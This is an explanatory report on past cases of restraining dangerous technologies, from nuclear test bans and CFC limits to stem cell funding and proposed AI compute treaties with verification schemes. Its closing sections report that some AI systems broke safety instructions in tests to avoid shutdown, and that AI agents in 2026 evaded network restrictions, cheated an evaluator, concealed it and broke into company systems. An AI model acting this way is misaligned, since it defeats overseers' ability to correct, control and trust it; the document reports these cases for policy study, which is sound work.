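In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which produces results faster than waiting for them to catch the disease. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) estimates that such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. Nobody ran one for a Covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Challenge trials were rare but not forbidden, and researchers had carried out at least 60 for other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

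The estimates are rough. Korzekwa puts the cost of resisting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, well above the range in the table. He is most unsure who would have received the money. A power company can't charge people for the cleaner air that nuclear power brings, for example, and Pfizer might have sold few extra doses by finishing two months earlier. He is unsure whether the financial temptation was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and says this uncertainty is the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance at all.

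Another problem with geoengineering as an example is that governments can put it off. The usual proposal, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, would cool the planet within months or years, so a government could wait until warming became much more costly. Korzekwa is therefore not surprised that none has started, but he finds the lack of research harder to explain. Opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though showing that would require experiments.

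### How people resisted

Korzekwa thinks social norms were powerful, especially when regulation backed them. A drug company that defied the regulator by infecting volunteers would lose its standing among doctors and might not survive. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something good. Expert panel members may have the opposite incentive if they share the credit for successful research.

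Scientists had the most influence early on. For years most climate scientists avoided geoengineering. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published an article on using particles to cool the planet. Within two years the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold. Crutzen alone was enough to break the informal taboo, and a single laboratory can break a voluntary pause in the same way.

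Limits on use can also slow development. The cost of building nuclear plants fell with experience until about 1970. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Korzekwa, who considers much of the safety oversight misguided, says it raised construction costs in the United States tenfold. Norms also varied by country, and France kept building plants while Italy banned nuclear power.

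Korzekwa and Maas both expect restraint to be harder with AI. Korzekwa notes that inspectors can recognise a half-built nuclear plant but might struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. Slowing the construction of nuclear plants also limits the waste they produce, but slowing AI development would not be enough if a single system could endanger everyone. According to Maas, restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to one institution, none of which fits AI well.

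### Abandoned AI projects

Companies and public bodies do abandon AI systems. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies for examples. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a suspension, withdrawal or something similar, and 91 of those, about 4 per cent of all entries, were real abandonments. The database mostly covers systems that were already in use and had caused trouble, so this figure is not the share of all AI projects that are abandoned.

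To find projects that ended earlier, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, including a system for spotting fraudulent cryptocurrency users and a chatbot for people applying for public assistance.

The reasons differ greatly between the two sources. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, played a part in 81 of the 91 incidents but only three of the 12 projects in the survey. In 11 of the 12 projects, the developers had practical difficulties, such as poor data or a model that did not perform well enough. Half of the projects were short of money, computing power or expertise. Much of the difference arises because Chappidi and Singh took the incidents from a database of controversies. The 12 projects are also too few to represent the industry.

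The reason an organisation gives in public may also be incomplete. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, worried that it would spread misinformation. When Stanford took the model down, a university spokesperson mentioned the cost of running it.

Many suspensions did not last. Chappidi and Singh left out systems that returned, including Uber's self-driving cars, which the company suspended in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued operating in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents expected to revive their projects if they got more time or staff, and others had found it easier to buy a similar system.

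The study is useful evidence that organisations drop AI systems for ordinary reasons, and that most of those surveyed had no formal process for deciding whether to build one. It provides little evidence on whether a frontier developer would give up a powerful model because of a danger to the world, since a company that scraps a chatbot can carry on with the rest of its business.

### Geoengineering after Harvard's cancelled experiment

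Harvard's SCoPEx project shows how activity can halt in one place while going on in another. The team planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. They arranged a flight in Sweden for June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected to the whole line of research. The project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted the Swedish public, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, before any flight had taken place.

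Two kilograms of dust posed negligible physical danger. Opponents worried mainly about where the research would lead, and the committee treated this concern as a proper subject for public discussion. Few expert panels have contributed so directly to stopping an experiment.

In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, but the company continued in the United States, where it sells "cooling credits". Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. That year ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, committed about £57 million to studies of ways to cool the planet, including some small outdoor experiments.

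It is unclear from the timing whether Harvard's restraint led others, some of them less careful, to enter the field, as supporters of the race argument could say. Make Sunsets began while SCoPEx still existed, and ARIA might have funded the same research even if the Harvard balloon had flown. To show that the halt displaced research, somebody would have to estimate what researchers elsewhere would have done without it, as economists have tried to do for stem cells.

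### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell. Scientists could use federal grants to study existing cell lines, but not to create or study new ones. The policy did not restrict money from states, companies or charities, so it was not a ban. It also allowed the first federal grants for this research. But the previous administration had led scientists to expect more, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines. President Obama lifted the limits in 2009.

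Scientists who wanted to use newer embryonic stem cell lines had to raise private money and keep that work physically separate from anything the government paid for. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," said Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who was studying how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the United States had lost because of the policy. They took 16 important early papers on the cells from a list NIH published in June 2001, and counted the papers that cited them each year until 2007. They classed each citing paper as American or foreign by the corresponding author's address.

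The American share of science was falling anyway as other countries invested more, so the study compared embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. Few laboratories could switch from one field to the other, and the government had placed no special limits on RNA interference.

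Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the policy Americans and foreigners each publish 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. A few years later, Americans publish 160 papers on RNA interference and foreigners 200, so American output has fallen to 80 per cent of foreign output for reasons unrelated to embryos. Without the policy, American output on stem cells should also be 80 per cent of foreign output. If it is 48 per cent instead, American output is 60 per cent (48/80) of its expected level, and the estimated effect of the policy is a 40 per cent fall.

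By this method, Furman and colleagues found that American output was about 51 per cent below its expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the average shortfall was 29 per cent, and by 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

Bush's August decision cannot explain most of the decline in 2001, because a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. They acknowledge that uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may also have discouraged some of the later work. Scientists may start leaving a field as soon as they think the government might restrict it.

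### How American scientists recovered

Richer universities got around the limits most easily. At the top 25 American universities, output fell by about 33 per cent on average, then almost fully recovered after 2003. At other American universities it fell by about 46 per cent and recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Donors could replace federal grants because the field was small. The government spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005.

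Collaboration abroad also helped. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001, but the policy had no apparent effect on it after that, while the number by Americans alone fell much further. A scientist in California could leave the work on newer cell lines to a partner in Israel or Britain and do another part of the project at home. State governments also funded research, but their first grants went out in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

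Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, followed the field until 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American output. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and identified the authors' countries. They also grouped other countries by whether their rules were flexible or constrained. Constrained rules usually made research on the cells illegal.

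| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with constrained rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on the cells in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so the years in which Furman's group saw the deepest fall hardly affect a total that runs to 2010. Because there were so few, many of the papers Furman's group counted probably cited the early work without using the cells. A setback of two or three years at the start of a field can have little effect on a ten-year total and still matter to people who wanted time to prepare for the field's results.

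Research also moved within the United States. Publication trends were similar across the states until about 2007. Publications then rose sharply in the five states that had begun funding the research early, including California and Massachusetts, and fell in the states that never funded it.

### Did other countries take over the work?

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns the creation of new cell lines, the work that Bush's policy targeted most directly. Vakili and colleagues report a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that the American share of this work fell by about 6 per cent relative to American performance in the field as a whole. Between 2002 and 2005, countries with flexible rules had a share of this work almost 18 per cent higher than their share of the whole field. Americans collaborated with those countries especially often on new lines.

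Dominique McMahon interviewed people in China, India and Brazil, and several said their countries had seen regenerative medicine, which includes stem cell treatments, as a good field to enter because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue it. Opponents of unilateral restraint expect this response, though the interviewees may have exaggerated their countries' foresight.

Flexible rules alone did not make a country a leader in human embryonic stem cell research, because research moves more easily to places that already have the skills. China had flexible rules and published 13 per cent of the papers on RNA interference, but only 6 per cent of the stem cell papers. Singapore and Israel each published 1 per cent of the RNA interference papers but 4 per cent of the stem cell papers. Israeli scientists had been working on the cells since the 1990s, some with the American who first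 isolated them.

Restrictive rules had a larger effect than Bush's limits on funding. Germany's share of the stem cell papers was about half its share in the comparison fields, and Japan's was less than half. These figures do not prove that German or Japanese research moved to Singapore, because when one country publishes less, the other countries' shares rise even if they publish no more than before.

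### Telling a slower field from a relocated one

A better test would compare the number of papers in each place with the number expected without the restriction. Suppose a field would have produced 100 papers a year, 40 of them in a country that then imposes limits that halve its output.

| What happens | Restricting country | Everywhere else | World total | Restricting country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
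| No restriction | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| The field slows | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| Half the lost work moves | 20 | 70 | 90 | 22% |
| All the lost work moves | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

The restricting country's share is almost the same in the last three rows. The method that Furman and colleagues used would show a fall of 50 per cent if the field slowed and about 63 per cent if all the lost work moved abroad, so a large estimate alone cannot show which happened, but the world total can. Furman's group found no statistically significant change in the field as a whole compared with RNA interference, which is consistent with either complete relocation or a slowdown too small for them to detect.

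Researchers can also change subjects without moving. When Furman's group used other stem cell research as the comparison instead, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They considered this a poor comparison because scientists who gave up on human embryos could easily turn to adult or animal cells, so the policy would have affected both fields. For a dangerous technology, this switch could be the best result, since scientists would keep their jobs and nobody would do the hazardous experiment.

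Paper counts can mislead when a single success is enough to cause harm. A restriction might halve the number of papers without delaying the most dangerous result, if the laboratory closest to it is in another country. It could also delay that result by years while barely changing the number of papers. To measure a restriction's effect, researchers would need to record when laboratories reached milestones and whether the first to reach them had lost or gained funding, staff or partners because of the restriction.

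Comparable measurements for other restricted fields are scarce. The 2014 funding pause on gain-of-function research is an obvious case to study, but so few laboratories did the work that statistical comparison is difficult. Stem cell research was also unusually easy to continue, because the American limits covered only one source of money, patients and donors wanted the research to succeed, and capable scientists in other countries could do it legally. A restriction on mirror life would meet much less resistance of this kind.

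## Treaties in which rivals stopped together

When only one country restricts a field, others can continue the work, as they did with stem cells. Rival governments have sometimes avoided this problem by stopping together. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and in 1987 governments began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Expert panels influenced both agreements, but neither ended a line of research.

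### The Geneva experts

Nuclear tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a later American government study that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about whether inspectors were needed. In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that no country could explode a bomb without others recording it, so a promise without inspections would be enough. Eisenhower replied that only the largest tests were sure to be noticed. The exchange appears in the U.S. Department of State's history of the negotiations, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*.

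In March 1958 the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons and said it would feel free to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. Both kept testing, and by the autumn the Soviets were testing again. But the Soviet halt embarrassed Washington and helped bring about a meeting of scientists from both sides in Geneva that summer.

Governments asked the scientists only about detection. The official title of their work, given in the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958), refers to "the Possibility of Detecting Violations of a Possible Agreement". Eisenhower had insisted in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (June 1958) that the talks would not commit anyone to suspending tests. The Soviet delegates spent the first two days pressing the West to agree that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates refused because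 they considered that a political question, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the CIA.

The experts agreed on these capabilities for a worldwide network of monitoring posts:

| Where the bomb explodes | Main evidence | What the network could do |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | Sound, fallout, radio signals | Probably identify explosions down to one kiloton |
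| In the ocean | Sound travelling through water | Detect even small explosions up to 10,000 km away |
| Underground | Seismic waves | Detect one kiloton, but rarely tell it from an earthquake |
| At very high altitude | Radiation reaching satellites, light, changes in the upper air | Unknown, because neither side described any experience of such tests |

The need to detect underground tests determined the size of the network. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, at least five stations had to record clearly which way the ground first moved. The Western delegation calculated that meeting this requirement for one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts, while the Soviets proposed 100. The two sides settled on identifying explosions of five kilotons or more, which required 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about 30 specialists. Even then, between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year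 would remain unexplained. Inspectors would have to visit those sites to look for fresh tunnels, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

Before the conference, many American delegates had suspected that the Soviets wanted a ban they could break in secret. Scoville changed his mind when the Soviets pressed for a more sensitive network than the West did. He predicted that they would openly abandon an agreement rather than risk being caught breaking it.

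### The pause of 1958 to 1961

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviets did not resume. He was prepared to renew the pause each year if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. All three countries hurried to finish their tests before negotiations opened on 31 October, but the Soviets continued until 3 November. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests in 1958 and none in 1959.

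Some of those last American tests, held underground, made a permanent ban harder to agree on. Their seismic signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as the experts had expected from the single earlier test available. A group of American seismologists concluded that the experts' conclusions about five-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kilotons. Burr and Montford say this alarm later proved mistaken.

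Officials discussed the new data on 30 December, as the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted a treaty that banned only tests other countries could detect and identify, starting with atmospheric tests. The president's science advisers listed this as an option but warned that by itself it would probably do little to slow weapons development.

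In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed such a ban to Khrushchev as a first step. He pointed out in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1959) that a simple control system could be "readily derived from the Geneva experts' report", without automatic inspections on Soviet soil. Khrushchev did not accept, and the talks returned to underground tests. By 1960 the Americans were proposing to ban only those above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. They eventually reduced their demand for yearly inspections from 20 to seven, but the Soviets would never allow more than three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

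Meanwhile, the pause was fragile. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer felt bound by it, though he promised to give notice before testing. France, which had made no promise to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union warned in May 1961 that further French tests might force it to resume. France did not test again for several months, but the Soviet Union still announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later.

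American intelligence officers tried to explain the Soviet decision to resume testing in the U.S. Department of State's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought that Soviet commanders wanted to test new weapons, particularly defences against missiles, and that Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. They were guessing at motives, but preparations at the test site had been under way for many months. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed its tests. In 1962 there were 178 tests, more than in any other year.

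The Soviets ended the pause openly, as Scoville had predicted, so better detection would not have prevented it.

### The treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for a test ban agreement. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides already trusted their own means of detection. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text in ten days.

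The treaty, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The ban includes explosions for peaceful purposes, which other countries could not easily have told apart from weapons tests. Underground explosions remain legal unless radioactive debris crosses a border. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, and a country may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

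In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) said that the treaty "prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". He assured senators that American laboratories would keep developing weapons and testing them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on continued testing and better monitoring.

Nobody had asked the Geneva experts whether testing should end, yet the treaty banned the tests they had found easy to identify and left most of the others legal. Their report did not require this division, because they had also concluded that a network of monitoring posts, with some inspections, would deter secret underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on the inspections.

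The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. Of the 2,056 nuclear tests in the Arms Control Association's count, about 1,450 took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

A later pause in testing lasted longer. Russia stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and negotiations for a treaty banning all nuclear tests followed. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not come into force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, between 1999 and October 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested. This time the Cold War was over, the main nuclear powers had decades of test results, and the new treaty's organisation had built a worldwide monitoring network.

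### How governments phased out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

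In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries were to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had by then measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica but had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and the strongest evidence came out over the following months. Governments acted on a measured change and a well-supported theory, which was more evidence than the panels on mirror life or the Brookhaven collider had.

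The protocol also gave experts a continuing part in the decisions. The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) includes an article on "assessment and review", which requires members to reconsider the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. As the evidence of damage grew, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Unlike the Geneva experts, who produced a single report, the ozone panels could see what a limit had achieved and report again.

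This was easier because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were the best placed to develop and sell substitutes. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the CFCs. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out of the treaty. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid much of the cost of switching.

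The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, but not research. Its preamble, reproduced in the University of Oslo's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, promotes research on alternatives. Laboratories can still obtain the banned chemicals under a worldwide exemption. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2021) extended that exemption indefinitely in the United States.

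Some producers cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although no country admitted making it. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to help trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

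### What made joint restraint hold

Two successes are too few to prove which conditions a treaty needs, but the 1958 pause is a useful comparison because it failed with the same rivals who signed the 1963 treaty.

The ability to detect tests determined what the 1963 treaty covered, but it does not explain why the treaty lasted. Atmospheric tests were just as easy to detect in 1961, when the Soviets resumed them. Detection mainly stops a country from doing what the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention, which was to cheat in secret while its rivals kept their word. Slow detection can still be useful. Illegal CFC producers operated for several years before scientists reported the rise in emissions, but one factory's emissions did limited harm in that time.

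Agreement was easier because a few governments or companies controlled most of the activity, and not all of them had to join. France and China stayed outside the test ban, but the superpowers kept to it because neither country could soon match their arsenals. Outsiders can matter more when a member is already looking for an excuse. In 1961, before the ban, the Soviet Union cited French testing as a possible reason to resume its own tests.

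The biggest change between the testing pause that ended in 1961 and the 1963 treaty was how much the nuclear powers had to give up. The pause had stopped all their tests, while the treaty let them keep testing underground at greater expense. Under the Montreal Protocol, CFC producers likewise had other chemicals to sell. In both treaties, governments gave up one way of getting what they wanted but kept another, so the treaties are weak precedents for giving up a goal.

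The treaties carried different penalties. Under the test ban, a country that cheated risked exposure and a return to testing by the other side, and Kennedy told the Senate that American laboratories would be ready. The same threat had not deterred Khrushchev during the pause. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put steadier pressure on countries, because those that stayed out lost business every year.

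### Counting chips and training runs

Around 2012, Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposed a treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with a body of experts to make decisions. More recent proposals on AI deal mainly with how each side could tell whether the other was cheating, the same problem that occupied the Geneva experts.

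Most proposed AI treaties would limit the computing used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a type introduced in 2022, would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site.

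The limit on chips is so low because a thousand of them could finish a run of 10²⁴ calculations in about a month. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 80 years for the run, and 16 would need about five.

Inspectors could look for four things:

- **Chips.** Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to find.
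- **Data centres.** Owners would declare their sites. Satellites could look for undeclared ones, which need large buildings and cooling equipment.
- **Power.** A site with 100,000 H100s would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A site with a thousand would need only one or two, no more than many ordinary factories use.
- **Training runs.** Inspectors would also have to know whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

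Yonadav Shavit (2023) suggested a way to check training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record. If one per cent of the chips at a site had been used illegally, and each left evidence, checking 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But inspectors who sampled only declared chips would not find an undeclared site.

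*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. These include security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections.

Baker and colleagues also say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. A monitoring device must resist tampering by a government that physically holds it, and it must not leak trade or military secrets. Chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so repeating a calculation does not always give the same answer. Inspectors therefore need a way to tell harmless differences from false records. Some training now consists largely of having a model produce many answers and learn from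 the best, which looks much like serving customers. In a demonstration, rival governments would need to try to fool each other's equipment, and engineers would need to test their own.

AI training is more like an underground nuclear test than one in the atmosphere, because it sends no distinctive signal across borders. To detect it, outsiders would need the kind of access that Khrushchev refused.

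### The case against an AI treaty

One objection is that the limits would go out of date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, developers would need only an eighth as much, and the 16 chips that would have taken five years to match a banned model could do it in less than eight months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and would restrict research into more efficient training as well as the training itself, but inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips. Restricting research would also go further than the test ban or the Montreal Protocol, which left scientists free to continue their work.

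Sceptics also expect governments to hide facilities. Supporters reply that a secret project would need scarce chips, electricity and skilled staff, any of which might give it away, and that a small project would progress slowly. When Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, defended the test ban, he too accepted that the Soviets might cheat but thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty. Kennedy could add that no illegal test would give the Soviets enough of an advantage to overcome American nuclear forces. Supporters of an AI treaty would find that harder to argue, because many of them believe that the first country to build a superhuman system could gain an overwhelming advantage or lose control of it. If they are right, even one undetected project could be disastrous, and an AI treaty would need much more reliable inspections than the test ban did.

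Whoever enforces the treaty could also abuse that power. An authority that could inspect every large data centre might learn companies' secrets or spy on their users, and one that could switch off chips remotely might do so to harm a political opponent. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also let members sabotage or destroy a dangerous project's hardware, which could start the kind of conflict a treaty is supposed to prevent. Baker and colleagues agree that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. For instance, monitoring devices could report only whether a site had kept the rules, and each side could examine their design before installing them. Such safeguards would limit what inspectors learned, but would not settle who decides when a violation justifies force. Countries outside a coalition led by the United States and China would have little reason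 to trust those two governments with that decision.

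## What AI panels, open letters and surveys have asked for

Independent researchers wrote the draft treaty on AI. Governments have set up two international panels to assess AI, but neither has proposed a treaty or any other kind of halt, and their terms keep both from recommending policy. The calls to stop or slow down have come in open letters, and one man who signed two of those letters leads both panels.

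### The 2009 panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Under the broad terms of reference published by AAAI, the 25 members were to consider machines that might surpass human intelligence and respond to concerns about "loss of human control". They were also to consider the value of "formulating guidelines for guiding research" and of policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. Guidelines presuppose that research continues, so the panel was not asked to consider a halt, though the terms left members free to raise one.

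*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They also doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The group that studied these fears thought the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt too much on radical outcomes. It suggested explaining to people outside the field why scientists were comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

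The panel did want more research on safety. Members agreed that better ways to check the range of things a complex system might do would help, and some wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that its likelihood could be studied. They also advised preparing for criminals and hostile governments to use AI in malicious software, although the two chairs knew of no such case.

The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly for its associations with the molecular biologists' 1975 meeting. But the chairs pointed out that the biologists had met during a moratorium, amid urgent and fast-moving developments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The interim report doesn't mention a moratorium anywhere else. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful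 study but "no high urgency for immediate action". He wrote that the warnings had come from outside the field and struck members as alarmist, but that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

The AAAI panel's members recommended no halt because they thought the danger was remote, so they didn't need the race argument. All of them worked in or close to AI, which may have made them more willing to dismiss outsiders' fears. They were right that no AI system in 2009 was close to escaping human control.

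### Panels that inform without recommending

By the time governments commissioned their own assessment, many leading researchers no longer thought the danger was remote. In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for what became the International AI Safety Report. The British government said in its statement on the plan that the report would not make "policy or regulatory recommendations". According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to this second edition and together had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel had members nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

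In the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, the writers considered a wide range of futures plausible for the years to 2030. Progress might slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems began to accelerate AI research. A government might see no need for a halt if it expected a slowdown, but think one urgent if it expected dramatic acceleration. The writers did not choose between these futures, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* confirms that they made no specific policy recommendations. In an interview before the February 2026 summit in India, quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio, who chairs the project, said that AI was advancing much faster than ways of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

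The United Nations panel has a similar limit but was appointed more formally. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Their terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara. No country may have more than two members. The panel elected two chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

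In its first report, from July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In its *FAQ*, the panel answers a question about whether it seeks to slow AI innovation by saying that it is not a regulator and "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The resolution that created the panel also limits it to "the non-military domain". This excludes autonomous weapons and leaves the panel badly placed to examine the race argument, because the fear that a rival will gain a military advantage is one of the main reasons governments give for not slowing down.

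The panel reported that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Companies set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, with no standard outside check. Governments face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because by the time they have good evidence, it may be too late to act. The summary and the chapter on governance discuss better testing, regulation, voluntary commitments and help for countries that lack expertise, but not a halt.

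In September the panel published a brief on an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during the company's cybersecurity training and tests. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The release describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". But the panel's page on *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* says the brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options "rather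 than issuing recommendations". The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen.

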